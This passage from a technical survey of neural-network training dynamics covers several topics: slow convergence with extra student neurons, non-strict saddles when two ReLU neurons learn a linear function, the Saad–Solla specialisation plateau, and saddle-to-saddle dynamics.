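The solution is ε(t) = 1/(1/ε₀ + 2t/π), so ε falls like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³. If ε₀ = 0.1, the loss starts at about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and is still about 10⁻⁶ after 100 units of time. A lone student's loss falls like e^(−t) near its solution, so from the same initial loss it would be below 10⁻⁴⁶ by then.

Some starts avoid the slowdown. If all the students are equal, they behave like one student, and if they all point along v, only their total length has to converge. Both cases converge exponentially, so the lower bound has to exclude them. Xu and Du track the distances between the students' components perpendicular to v. They prove that, for random starts that satisfy their conditions, the sum of these distances falls no faster than 1/t under gradient flow, and that the loss is at least on the order of the cube of this sum. The rate t⁻³ is therefore exact, and even one extra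 student slows convergence from exponential to t⁻³.

The slowdown depends on the step sizes. *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang, 2024) illustrates this with the function x⁴/4. A gradient step with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηx². If η is constant, this factor approaches 1 as x shrinks, so convergence is slow. With η = 1/(4x²), every step multiplies x by ¾.

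For functions of several variables, the method alternates many short steps with one long one. The short steps bring the weights to the bottom of a valley, called a ravine, and the long step moves them along it. For two students and one teacher, this provably converges at a nearly exponential rate near the solutions. The step size for the long step is the excess loss divided by the squared norm of the gradient, so using the method requires knowing the minimum loss, which is zero here.

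Extra students can also help in an earlier phase. *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration* (2020) studies a single teacher with quadratic activation and finds that more students speed up gradient descent. For one student, its bound on the time to get near the teacher grows with the logarithm of 1 over the initial overlap. Several random students start with a larger combined overlap, which shortens this first phase. But Davis and colleagues point out that extra dimensions in the related problem of matrix sensing slow the final convergence, as extra students do in Xu and Du's case.

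## Two ReLU neurons learning a linear function

The loss of two ReLU neurons that learn a linear function has a continuous family of non-strict saddles. No general theorem keeps gradient descent away from them, so a convergence proof has to follow the weights. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, do this for Gaussian inputs x, labels a·x and the student

f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁·x) − v₂ReLU(w₂·x).

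Here a is a fixed vector, v₁ and v₂ are output weights that start positive, and training updates both layers. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the student matches the target when v₁w₁ = a and v₂w₂ = −a. The problem is a minimal version of training an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Many earlier proofs exclude linear targets or remove the linear part of the labels before training.

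### The bad family

A positive factor can move inside a ReLU, so the loss depends only on the products p = v₁w₁ and q = v₂w₂. Let θ be the angle between them. The formula of Cho and Saul then gives, after some rearrangement,

L = |a|²/4 + ¼|p − q − a|² − (|p||q|/2π)(sin θ − θ cos θ).

The last bracket is zero at θ = 0 and positive at every other angle up to π. If the two neurons point the same way, the loss is therefore at least |a|²/4, and it equals |a|²/4 exactly when p − q = a. These points form the family

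v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a, v₂w₂ = ca, with c > 0 or c < −1.

For c between −1 and 0 the neurons would point in opposite directions.

When c > 0, both neurons point along a. On the half-space a·x > 0 the student outputs (c + 1)a·x − c a·x = a·x, which is correct. On the other half-space both neurons are inactive and the student outputs zero, which accounts for the loss of |a|²/4. For c < −1 the two half-spaces swap roles. The velocity is zero because a neuron's gradient depends only on the errors on inputs that activate it, and those errors are all zero.

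Tinaz and colleagues prove that, with positive output weights, the only other stationary points are the global minima. Their argument divides each neuron's gradient by its output weight and adds the two results. At a stationary point the sum is zero, which requires

θ(p + q) = sin θ (|p| q/|q| + |q| p/|p|).

The vectors p + q and |p| q/|q| + |q| p/|p| have the same length. Either that length is zero or θ = sin θ, which holds only when θ = 0. If the length is zero, then p = −q, and the remaining equation gives p = a. If θ = 0, the remaining equation gives p − q = a, which is the bad family.

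### Why the saddles are not strict

To second order, a small change in the weights near a point of the bad family affects the loss only through p − q. The student computes the linear function (p − q)·x on the active half-space. Moving the boundary of that half-space contributes only at third order, because the error near the boundary is close to zero. There are 2d + 2 weights and p − q has d components, so the Hessian has d + 2 zero eigenvalues. The other d eigenvalues, none of them negative, are (v₁² + v₂²)/2, which occurs d − 1 times, and (|w₁|² + |w₂|² + v₁² + v₂²)/2, which occurs once.

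Three of the flat directions run along the family itself: one changes c, and two shift length between a neuron's input and output weights. The remaining d − 1 tilt both neurons sideways together. If |a| = 1 and both p and q move by s in a direction perpendicular to a, the formula for the loss gives a change of about

−|s|³/(6πc²(c + 1)²).

The loss falls to either side of these points, but only at third order, so they are saddles when the input has at least two dimensions. With one input dimension there is no sideways direction, and they are local minima. Tinaz and colleagues check only the Hessian, because they call a stationary point a non-strict saddle whenever its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no negative one.

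As with x³, the Hessian here has no negative eigenvalue, so the centre-stable manifold theorem cannot rule out convergence from a set of starting points with positive volume. The blow-up method of Achour and colleagues does not help either, for the same reason that it does not help at the non-strict saddles that neuron splitting creates.

Other problems of similar size are easier. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) treats two students with two ReLU teachers, where the saddles away from zero weights are strict, so the zero-volume argument does apply. *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2022) extends the centre-stable manifold theorem to ReLU losses that lack second derivatives at some points. It studies networks with biases, a single input spread evenly over an interval and a linear target αx + β. Even there, the theorem excludes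 most of the saddles but not all. To conclude that a run reaches a global minimum, the paper has to assume that the run converges with a final loss below a threshold. For two hidden neurons this threshold equals the loss of the best constant prediction, and it shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider.

### Alignment

For the first neuron, gradient flow on the population loss is

dw₁/dt = (v₁/2)[a − p + (1 − θ/π)q + (sin θ/π)|q| w₁/|w₁|].

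The second neuron follows the same equation with p and q exchanged and −a in place of a. If all weights start at a small scale σ, then p and q are of order σ², so a dominates the bracket. What remains is

dw₁/dt ≈ (v₁/2)a, dv₁/dt ≈ ½a·w₁.

The first neuron therefore turns towards a and the second towards −a. They separate whatever the initial angle between them, because their output weights have opposite signs.

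These approximate equations have an exact solution. If |a| = 1, v₁ and |w₁| both start at σ, and w₁ starts perpendicular to a, as it nearly does for a random start in high dimension, then v₁ = σ cosh(t/2), the component of w₁ along a is σ sinh(t/2), and the perpendicular part stays at σ. The angle θ₁ between w₁ and a satisfies tan θ₁ = 1/sinh(t/2), so it falls to π/20, or 9 degrees, after about 5.1 units of time, regardless of σ.

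Once the neurons are opposed, no input activates both of them, and each learns as if it were alone. If p = sa and q = −sa with balanced weights, gradient flow reduces to

ds/dt = |a|s(1 − s),

and the loss is ½|a|²(1 − s)². A single linear neuron follows the same equation at twice the speed. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (2024) proves that this factor of exactly two holds for two-layer ReLU networks without biases on a general class of data sets.

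Together, the two solutions approximate a whole run. The table uses |a| = 1 and σ = 10⁻⁴, the scale in one experiment by Tinaz and colleagues.

| Time | Angle between w₁ and a | v₁ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 5.1 | 9° | 0.0006 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.8° | 0.007 | 0.500 |
| 15 | 0.06° | 0.09 | 0.492 |
| 17.1 | 0.02° | 0.25 | 0.439 |
| 20 | below 0.01° | 0.74 | 0.102 |
| 25 | below 0.01° | 1.00 | 0.00002 |

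As in phase retrieval, the neurons find their directions while the loss is still flat, here to three decimal places.

The rigorous proof has to control everything the approximation drops. Tinaz and colleagues assume that three bounds hold up to some step and show that they still hold at the next: each output weight stays at least half its initial size, no neuron turns significantly away from its target direction, and no norm grows by more than a factor of 1 + μ|a| per step, where μ is the step size. Under these bounds and with |a| = 1, the component of w₁ along a grows by between μv₁/4 and 3μv₁/4 per step, while the perpendicular part hardly changes. Both angles are then at most π/20 after about 404/(μ|a|) steps, or 404/|a| units of time.

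That is roughly eighty times longer than the approximate solution needs. Because the proof allows the weights to grow exponentially throughout this time and still requires them to be small at the end, its stated constants require σ to be at most about 4 × 10⁻³⁵⁸ √|a|, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. The explicit bound on the chance of an unsuitable start is also loose, and gives no information unless the input has more than five million dimensions. In the approximate solution the weights grow only about sixfold during alignment, so these numbers result from the method of proof and not the difficulty of the problem. The paper describes its initialisation as moderately small, which is more accurate for the values used in its experiments than for those its constants require.

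### Growth

The origin, where all weights are zero, is also a stationary point, with loss |a|²/2. With a small initialization, the weights start near the origin and move away from it in the second phase. To leading order they grow like e^(|a|t/2), so the phase lasts on the order of log(√|a|/σ)/|a|. The proven bound on this time is 32 log(√|a|/σ)/|a|, and by then both output weights are at least √|a|/4.

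The neurons must not turn back while they grow. Suppose that w₁ is within π/20 of a, and w₂ within π/20 of −a. The angle θ between them is then at least 9π/10. One gradient step replaces w₁ by a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of w₁ itself and the vector

a + (1 − θ/π)v₂w₂.

If both of these vectors lie in the cone of directions within π/20 of a, so does their combination. The factor 1 − θ/π is at most 1/10, and the bounds on the norms keep |v₂w₂| below 4.2|a|. The second term therefore has length at most 0.42|a| and points almost opposite to a. It shortens the vector but tilts it by less than 7 degrees, within the cone's 9 degrees. The remaining margin allows for gradient errors of up to |a|/50 in the bracket, so the proof can later be extended to finite samples.

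A barrier argument bounds the output weights above by 2√|a|. The velocity of v₁ is negative when v₁ is above (5/3)√|a|, and a single step from below that level is too short to take it past 2√|a|.

To prove the lower limit, Tinaz and colleagues track the product v₁|w₁|. While the product is below |a|/4, the sum v₁ + |w₁| grows by a factor of at least 1 + μ|a|/8 per step. Between |a|/4 and |a|/2, neither factor decreases. Above |a|/2, a step may shrink each factor by at most a quarter, which leaves the product above |a|/4. So once the product reaches |a|/4, it never falls below that value.

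The product alone does not bound v₁ from below, since v₁ could be tiny and |w₁| huge. Balancedness rules this out, but with finite steps it holds only approximately. The difference b₁ = |w₁|² − v₁² changes at each step by

μ²(|∇L|² with respect to w₁ − |∂L/∂v₁|²).

The terms of order μ cancel for the same reason as under gradient flow, and the change is at most

6μ²(v₁² + |w₁|²)(|v₁w₁ − a|² + |v₂w₂ + a|²).

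During the growth phase, the errors in the last bracket can be as large as a constant times |a|², and the drift is at most 3300μ²|a|³ per step. Over the whole phase, this adds up to about 10⁵μ|a|² log(√|a|/σ). The proof assumes μ is at most 10⁻⁸/(|a| log(√|a|/σ)), which limits the total to about |a|/1000. The experiments used μ = 0.1 with |a| = 1.

### Refinement

In the last phase a PL inequality takes over. For positive output weights and θ > π/2, the squared gradients with respect to w₁ and w₂ add up to at least

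0.05 min(v₁², v₂²) L.

No spurious stationary point can satisfy this inequality, because its gradient is zero and its loss is not. The bad family has θ = 0, which is outside the region where the inequality holds. The cone argument from the growth phase shows that θ stays at 9π/10 or more, so the trajectory remains far inside that region. With v₁ and v₂ at least √|a|/4, the loss under gradient flow then falls at least as fast as e^(−|a|t/320).

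The proof of the inequality removes one variable at a time. Rescaling the input weights reduces it to the case v₁ = v₂ = 1. For fixed w₁ and w₂, the difference between the two sides is quadratic in a, so its minimum over all targets has an explicit formula. The worst ratio of |w₁| to |w₂| is 1, which leaves a function of θ alone. Tinaz and colleagues determine the sign of this function from a plot, not a proof. At θ = π/2 the function is only slightly positive, and the argument would fail there for a constant above about 0.08. Near the global minimum the true constant is 1, so the final convergence is much faster than the bound guarantees.

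Xu and Du had no PL inequality in the last phase of their proof because several student neurons were learning one teacher neuron. With two neurons, p and q are unique at the solution, but the weights are not, because doubling a neuron's output weight and halving its input weights leaves its output unchanged. This non-uniqueness rules out one-point convexity but not the PL inequality.

The norms must also stay bounded for all later steps. The bound on the drift in b₁ per step contains μ² times the squared errors |v₁w₁ − a|² and |v₂w₂ + a|², which in this phase shrink by a factor of 1 − κμ|a| per step for some constant κ. Summed over all steps, the errors form a geometric series that is at most 1/(κμ|a|) times its first term, so the total drift is of order μ. A constant bound per step would allow the total drift to grow without limit. The fast decay and the bounded norms depend on each other,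 so the proof must carry both from one step to the next.

Under gradient flow, the loss formula also helps rule out the bad family. Parallel neurons always have a loss of at least |a|²/4, and the loss never rises, so a run that has fallen below this level can never reach the bad family. The run in the table falls below it at about time 18.9, and before then the angle keeps the trajectory away from the bad family.

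### Runs that get stuck

Tinaz and colleagues also show a run that fails. They fixed the output weights at 1 and −1 and started both neurons near 1.5a. Gradient descent went to w₁ = 2a and w₂ = a, which is the saddle with c = 1. It ended there because, by the velocity formula, the neurons have equal and opposite velocities when both point along a, so the sum w₁ + w₂ stays at 3a while the difference w₁ − w₂ converges to a.

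Is this the end of the run or a long plateau? Near this saddle with |a| = 1, a shared sideways tilt s obeys, to leading order,

ds/dt = s²/(16π).

A tilt of 0.1 would need about 500 units of time to grow large, or 5,000 steps at a step size of 0.1, and a tilt of 0.01 would need ten times as long. At a strict saddle, the delay would grow only logarithmically as the tilt shrinks. The calculation suggests that exact gradient flow eventually leaves from most nearby starts, although Tinaz and colleagues do not prove this. A run of ordinary length is too short to distinguish this slow escape from getting stuck permanently.

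The other kind of failure is permanent. With ordinary random initialisation, the two output weights have the same sign half the time, and in the experiments at width two, training got stuck only in these cases. If both output weights are positive, the network's output is never negative, so its best possible output is zero on the half-space where a·x is negative. Its loss is therefore at least |a|²/4, the same value as on the bad family. The network attains this value when both neurons point along a and their weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, add up to a. No nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss, so these points are spurious local minima rather than saddles.

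An output weight could prevent this by changing sign early enough, but that is uncommon unless it starts near zero. In the approximate equations for small weights, an output weight ends with the sign of the sum of its initial value and the component of the neuron's initial input weights along a. It therefore changes sign only if that component has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude than the initial output weight. In 100 dimensions, the component is typically about a tenth of the length of the input weights. Under gradient flow, no output weight changes sign if each starts at least as large in magnitude as the norm of its neuron's input weights. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) uses constant signs in another setting to analyze positive and negative neurons separately.

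The convergence theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the two neurons have opposite output signs and that the size of each output weight is drawn from the same distribution as the length of a neuron's input weight vector, so neither output weight starts close to zero. Under these assumptions, with small enough initial weights and steps, gradient descent succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in d, even on a finite sample of size proportional to d. With Gaussian output weights, the probability of success is only a constant.

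### Wider networks

With k neurons and random signs, all output weights have the same sign with probability 2^(1−k), which is 1/8 for four neurons and about 1/500 for ten. In the experiments, networks with more than two neurons typically reached a global minimum. Tinaz and colleagues show individual trajectories and say that other random seeds gave the same behaviour, but they report no success rates.

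In their example with four neurons, the input weights of the neurons with positive output weights summed to a, and those of the neurons with negative output weights summed to −a, after each neuron's input weights were multiplied by the size of its output weight. No single neuron ended up along a or −a. Such solutions exist because a neuron with positive output weight and an opposed neuron with negative output weight together form a linear function, whatever direction they lie in. Two pairs can therefore split a into any two vectors that add up to it. These solutions form a continuous family even after rescaling, so the argument for width two does not carry over directly. Tinaz and colleagues suggest extending it by following the sums of the two groups instead of single neurons. Boursier and Flammarion have proved a related result about such sums, under stronger conditions on the data.

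Pairs also appear when the network has several outputs. Tinaz and colleagues trained networks on 3, 5 and 10 linear targets, using twice as many neurons as targets and small initial weights. By the end of training, the neurons had formed pairs with nearly opposite input weights and nearly opposite output weights, so each pair computed one linear function. The theorem does not cover this case, in which training must also determine which neurons pair up.

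## Approaching and leaving a symmetric saddle

When two ReLU neurons learn a linear function, they separate from the start because their output weights have opposite signs. If both output weights are positive, the teacher pulls both neurons in the same direction while they are small. They become nearly identical, which brings them close to a saddle. They must then separate again before the network can match its teacher.

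### The specialisation plateau

*Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) describes this process with exact equations. The student and teacher are two-layer networks with the error function (erf) as activation and all output weights fixed at 1. The teacher neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular and have unit length. Each training step uses one new example. When the number of inputs N is large, the overlaps between the neurons' weight vectors follow a closed set of differential equations, with time measured as the number of examples divided by N.

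In the main example, three students learn three teachers. The students soon have the same overlap with every teacher, and the loss stops falling. Much later, the students *specialise*, each turning towards a different teacher, and the loss falls to zero.

For small learning rates, the plateau is a stationary point at which all K students equal the same multiple of the sum of the teacher vectors. Each student has squared length 1/(2K − 1). For K = 3 the loss is 0.0203, which is 96% lower than the loss of 0.5 for a student network that outputs zero, even though no student matches one teacher more closely than another.

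This point is unstable. Suppose each student's overlap with its own teacher rises by a small amount r, while its overlaps with the others fall by r/(K − 1). To first order the loss does not change, but r grows by a factor of e in a time

(π/2K) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^(3/2),

divided by the learning rate. For K = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, this is about 217 units of time. Saad and Solla started the overlaps below 10⁻¹², and growth from there to 0.1 takes about 25 such periods, or 5,500 examples per input. The length of the plateau therefore depends on how different the students are at the start, but only logarithmically.

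*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) finds that the plateau's length is proportional to the number of students, while its height does not depend on that number.

### All stationary points of the two-neuron problem

In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Li, Wu and Wang analyse the smallest ReLU version of this plateau. The two teacher neurons, v₁ and v₂, are unit vectors at an angle α of at most 90 degrees. Gradient flow on the population loss trains two student neurons, w₁ and w₂, to match them. The inputs are Gaussian and all output weights are fixed at 1. The analysis uses two perpendicular unit vectors in the teachers' plane: the bisector b, which points along v₁ + v₂, and the splitting direction s, which points along v₁ − v₂.

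Their landscape theorem lists every stationary point at which both student weights are non-zero. Each is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. The table gives the students' positions and the loss for α = 90°, where a student network that outputs zero has a loss of 0.659.

| Stationary point | Students at α = 90° | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | One on each teacher | 0 |
| Both along b | Lengths add up to 1.511 | 0.089 |
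| Both along −b | Lengths add up to 0.097 | 0.657 |
| One along b, one along −b | Lengths 1.511 and 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Outside the teachers' plane (three or more inputs) | Both of length 0.847, tilted from b by 28.9° to opposite sides of the plane | 0.074 |

For other angles, the total length in the second row is

r₊ = (2/π)((π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)).

The proof starts with the velocity component outside the teachers' plane. The teachers contribute nothing to it, so the two students' contributions must cancel, which means that their components outside the plane lie on a single line. The four vectors therefore span at most three dimensions. If a student lies outside the plane, a symmetry argument shows that neither student has a component along s. This leaves one equation for the tilt, which has exactly one solution. If both students lie in the plane, the only solutions are those in the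 first four rows.

In 2017, Tian conjectured that two ReLU students with two ReLU teachers have no spurious local minima. The theorem settles this conjecture for angles up to 90 degrees. Tian gave a partial argument based on an inequality that he had checked only numerically. If the inequality holds, two students that point in different directions cannot be at a stationary point when both lie inside the cone between the teachers or both lie outside it. The argument does not cover one student inside and one outside, as at the saddle in the fourth row.

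Luo, Wu and Lee (2018) made further progress in *No spurious local minima in a two hidden unit Relu network*, assuming perpendicular teachers and students of fixed length 1. The new theorem needs neither assumption, but it excludes obtuse angles and points where a student weight is zero. The result cannot extend to all widths, because Safran and Shamir certified spurious minima for 6 to 20 neurons.

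### How training reaches the saddle

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles from w₁ to the two teachers, and γ the angle between the students. The direction of w₁ changes at the rate 1/(2π|w₁|) times the part of

(π − θ₁)v₁ + (π − θ₂)v₂ − (π − γ)w₂

that is perpendicular to w₁. The first two terms are the force from the teachers. The last term pushes the students apart, but it is negligible while w₂ is small. Because of the factor 1/|w₁|, small students turn quickly, in a time proportional to their initial length.

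When two teachers are less than 127.5° apart, the teacher force turns a student near their bisector towards the bisector rather than the nearer teacher. A teacher at angle θ from the student pulls it sideways in proportion to (π − θ) sin θ, which increases with θ up to about 63.8°. If the student drifts towards v₁, the sideways pull of v₂ grows and that of v₁ weakens, so the student turns back. Beyond a separation of 127.5°, each teacher is past the 63.8° maximum when measured from the bisector, so the nearer teacher pulls harder and the bisector is no longer stable.

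The same collapse is a risk in wider networks. Li and colleagues prove that, for any number of teachers with equal pairwise angles of at most 90°, the average teacher direction is the only one that maximises a student's correlation with the teacher's output, however many students there are. Some analyses simplify training by keeping only this correlation and dropping the interaction between students. This simplification cannot explain specialisation, because it makes the same direction best for every student.

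Once both students point along b, their lengths r₁ and r₂ follow

dr₁/dt = dr₂/dt = r_s − (r₁ + r₂)/2, with r_s = r₊/2.

The total length approaches r₊ exponentially, and the difference r₁ − r₂ stays constant. If the students start small, this difference is small, so both lengths end up close to r_s, which is about 0.755 at α = 90°. From any small start, they come within 1% of this value after about 4.6 units of time. In the linear problem, by contrast, smaller weights took longer to grow because the output weights also had to grow.

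The flow therefore moves toward the saddle w₁ = w₂ = r_s b. Li and colleagues prove that it comes within any chosen distance of this point in a bounded time if the initial weights are small enough, have comparable lengths and do not point almost exactly along −b. For Gaussian initial weights with a small enough scale, these conditions hold with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast in the dimension d.

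### Leap complexity

The form of the teacher explains why training finds the bisector before it separates the students. With z₁ = b·x and z₂ = s·x, the label is

y = ReLU(z₁ cos(α/2) + z₂ sin(α/2)) + ReLU(z₁ cos(α/2) − z₂ sin(α/2)).

Reversing the sign of z₂ only swaps the two terms of y, so y is even in z₂. We can expand y in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. The z₁ term has coefficient cos(α/2), and every term of first degree in z₂ is zero. The lowest-degree term in z₂ alone is (z₂² − 1)/√2, with coefficient sin²(α/2)/√π.

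*Leap complexity* measures this kind of obstacle. If we add the target's directions one at a time, each direction's leap is the lowest degree at which it appears in a term together with directions already added. The leap complexity is the smallest possible value of the largest leap over all orders. It extends the information exponent from single-direction targets to targets with several directions. Here the bisector has leap 1 and the splitting direction has leap 2.

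A degree-one term pulls a student toward a direction even if the student has no component along it yet. The pull of a degree-two term is proportional to the existing component, which at random initialization is only about 1/√d of the student's length. The split therefore starts small and grows exponentially, as the overlap does in phase retrieval.

The slow step depends on an exact symmetry between the teachers. If they have different output weights c₁ and c₂, the correlation between y and z₂ is ½(c₁ − c₂) sin(α/2), which is nonzero, so the splitting direction also has leap 1.

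### Why the students separate within the plane

Each eigenvector of the Hessian at the saddle moves the two students by the same vector or by opposite vectors. That vector lies along b, along s or along one of the d − 2 directions outside the teachers' plane. With μ = 2 sin(α/2)/(πr_s), which is 0.596 at α = 90°, the eigenvalues are as follows.

| Direction of movement | Students move together | Students move apart |
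|---|---|---|
| Along b | 1 | 0 |
| Along s | 1 − μ (0.404) | −μ (−0.596) |
| Outside the plane | 1 − μ/2 (0.702) | −μ/2 (−0.298) |

Every perturbation that keeps the students together decays. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to lengthening one student and shortening the other, which leads to another saddle of the same family. All other perturbations that separate the students grow, and the one that separates them within the plane grows at twice the rate of the rest.

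The factor of two comes from the inputs on which the teachers are active and the students are not. Move the students to r_s b + εe and r_s b − εe, where e is a unit vector perpendicular to b. To second order in ε, their total output changes only on a thin set of inputs near the boundary b·x = 0, where one student is active and the other is not. There it rises by up to ε|e·x|, and the thickness of the set is also proportional to ε|e·x|. On the boundary the teacher outputs sin(α/2)|s·x| while the students output almost nothing, so the rise reduces the error. The loss therefore falls in proportion to

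ε² E[(e·x)² |s·x|].

For e = s, the expectation is E|z|³ = 2√(2/π), where z is a standard Gaussian variable. For e outside the plane, it is half that, E|z| = √(2/π). A split within the plane moves the boundary most on the inputs where the teacher's output is largest.

The difference between the students along s grows faster but starts much smaller, because in high dimension almost all of their initial difference lies outside the plane. If the students start with length r, the difference along s is about r/√d and the difference outside the plane is about r. When the difference along s has grown by a factor G, the difference outside the plane has grown by a factor of only about √G. The difference along s reaches order 1 when G is about √d/r, and the difference outside the plane is then about √(r√d). The difference along s therefore dominates only if r√d is small.

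If the outside difference dominated, the run could pass near the saddle outside the plane. At α = 90° that saddle has a lower loss than the bisector saddle, so a loss that never rises does not rule out this detour.

Li and colleagues exclude it for some starts by comparing coordinates. The teachers exert a direct force only on the coordinates along s. Outside the plane, the flow only rescales each student's coordinates and couples them to the other student's. Suppose the students start on opposite sides of the bisector, and each student's coordinates outside the plane are at most a fixed multiple of its coordinate along s. These bounds persist and keep the run a positive distance from the saddles outside the plane. A Gaussian start meets these conditions with probability ½, but the multiple, and therefore the distance, depends on the start.

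### The time to escape

The split along s starts to grow before the students reach the saddle. While both students have length R, the split grows at the relative rate 2 sin(α/2)/(πR). While R is small, it grows at a rate of about r_s, so the split is proportional to R^μ. Since μ is less than 1, the angle between the students narrows even though the distance between them grows.

Let r now be the average initial length, and a the initial difference between the students along s. By the time the lengths are of order 1, the split is about a/r^μ, and near the saddle it grows like e^(μt). The escape time T, at which the students reach a fixed small distance from the bisector axis, is therefore

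T ≈ (1/μ) ln(r^μ/a).

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* proves that this formula is correct up to an error that does not grow with the dimension or as the initial weights shrink. For Gaussian initial weights with standard deviation σ, typical values are r ≈ σ√d and a ≈ σ, which gives

T ≈ (1/μ − 1) ln(1/σ) + ½ ln d.

At fixed σ, multiplying the dimension d by 100 adds ½ ln 100, or about 2.3 units of time, at every angle α. If the initial length is fixed instead, σ shrinks as d grows, so the increase at α = 90° is about 3.9.

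The angle affects the first term much more. For σ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 100, the formula gives about 11.7 units of time at 90°. At 10°, μ is only 0.056 and the time is about 237, although the loss on the plateau is only about 0.0001. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada found that gradient descent also takes longer to break the symmetry in networks like Saad and Solla's when the teacher vectors are more correlated. Natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient according to how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, had no plateau at small learning rates.

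The theorem about the escape time makes several assumptions about the start:

- The lengths of the two students differ by at most a fixed factor.
- The quantity r√d (1 + ln(√d/r) + ln d) is below a small constant.
- The difference a is at least a fixed fraction of r/√d.
- Both students have a positive component along the bisector.
- The students lie on opposite sides of the bisector along s.

With independent Gaussian weights, the last two conditions alone hold with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the theorem covers at most one in eight random starts. There is still no proof that holds with high probability from random starts.

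A separate theorem covers almost every initialization, large or small. It guarantees that no weight reaches zero in finite time and that the flow converges to the teachers in one of the two possible orders. The proof first excludes runs that hit the kink at zero, then uses the fact that almost every run avoids strict saddles. The theorem does not bound the convergence time.

The experiments suggest that the timing also holds outside the range the proof covers. Li and colleagues started from random weights with σ = 10⁻⁴ and ran each setting five times. The escape time grew linearly with ln d, with fitted slopes of 0.48 and 0.55, close to the predicted ½. The time from the escape to the global minimum hardly depended on d. For this σ, the quantity in the second condition is about 0.15 at d = 100 but already 1.7 at d = 1,000, so the theorem needs a much smaller σ to cover a hundredfold rise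 in dimension.

### Sequences of saddles

Some networks pass near several saddles in turn, a pattern called *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. The loss plateaus near each saddle and drops sharply between saddles. At many of these saddles, some neurons already fit part of the data while the others are still close to zero.

The first saddle is usually the origin. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, study what happens after training leaves it. A network is *homogeneous* of degree L if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. Near the origin the output is almost zero, so with squared error the flow approximately climbs the gradient of

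N(w) = Σᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; w),

the correlation between the labels and the network's output. The weights remain small, but their direction either converges to a stationary direction w\* of N on the unit sphere, or the weights shrink even further.

If N(w\*) is positive, the length ρ of the weight vector then grows according to

dρ/dt = L N(w\*) ρ^(L−1).

Escape from an initial length δ takes about ln(1/δ)/(2N(w\*)) units of time for L = 2 and 1/(L(L − 2)N(w\*)δ^(L−2)) for larger L. With N(w\*) = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, this is about 4.6 for L = 2 and 3,300 for L = 3. Escape is much slower for degrees L > 2 because the loss near the origin no longer falls at second order.

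Kumar and Haupt prove that, for small enough δ and under a second-order condition on w\*, all starts whose direction converges to w\* leave the origin along nearly the same path, which leads close to another saddle. In practice, w\* often assigns zero weight to most neurons, and under certain conditions those neurons stay near zero until the flow reaches this saddle. In one experiment, a network of 50 neurons with a quadratic activation learned a teacher with two such neurons from 100 examples. The loss dropped sharply and flattened again, and the neurons near zero before the drop were still near zero after it.

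The proof requires gradients to change smoothly, which excludes ReLU networks, though the experiments suggest that some of the findings carry over to them. In ReLU networks, the early phase typically leaves several neurons active, but together they compute what one neuron per layer could. The two students on the bisector behave this way, although the origin is not a stationary point for them because their output weights are fixed.

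The same mechanism repeats at later saddles. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025), the weights of the active neurons are near their values at the saddle, and the weights of the inactive neurons are near zero. Close to the saddle, the network's output is the output of the active neurons plus a term that is approximately homogeneous in the small weights. The small weights therefore behave as they would near the origin, with the active neurons' remaining error in place of the labels.

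Kumar and Haupt prove that if the flow starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time. During that time the small weights remain small but converge in direction, and this direction determines which neurons grow next. In their experiments, training then approached another saddle of the same kind, with more neurons active. They have not proved this step, and the full sequence remains open for deep networks in general. They also used the idea to design a training algorithm that adds neurons in directions chosen from the remaining error and retrains the network after each addition.

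Linear networks allow a complete description. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) considers a target whose independent components have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the singular values of the target matrix. As the initial scale ρ tends to zero, component i appears at time

ln(1/ρ)/(2σᵢ).

For ρ = 10⁻⁶ and strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the three components appear after about 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9 units of time. Between these times, the network stays near a saddle where it has learned the stronger components and none of the weaker ones. Each of these saddles is strict because, if component j is missing, weights of order ε can add a contribution λε² in its direction, which changes the loss by −σⱼλε² to leading order.

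*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds the same separation of times in networks that act on each coordinate separately. Each coordinate has its own delay, proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial scale, and then converges in a time that does not depend on that scale. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateaus without slowing the drops, which makes the steps more distinct.

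Features appear one at a time only if their strengths differ. Two equally strong components of a linear network reach their thresholds together. Saad and Solla's student units also all specialise together, because their teacher units are perpendicular and equally strong.

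## Training that ends at a spurious point

Training stalls near a saddle but usually moves on. A proof in phases can also show that training stalls for good because the weights converge to a point where the loss is too high.

### A filter that turns away from its teacher

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, prove both outcomes for one small convolutional network. It applies a single filter w to k separate patches Z₁, …, Z_k of the input and adds up the results with output weights:

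f(Z) = a₁ReLU(w·Z₁) + … + a_kReLU(w·Z_k).

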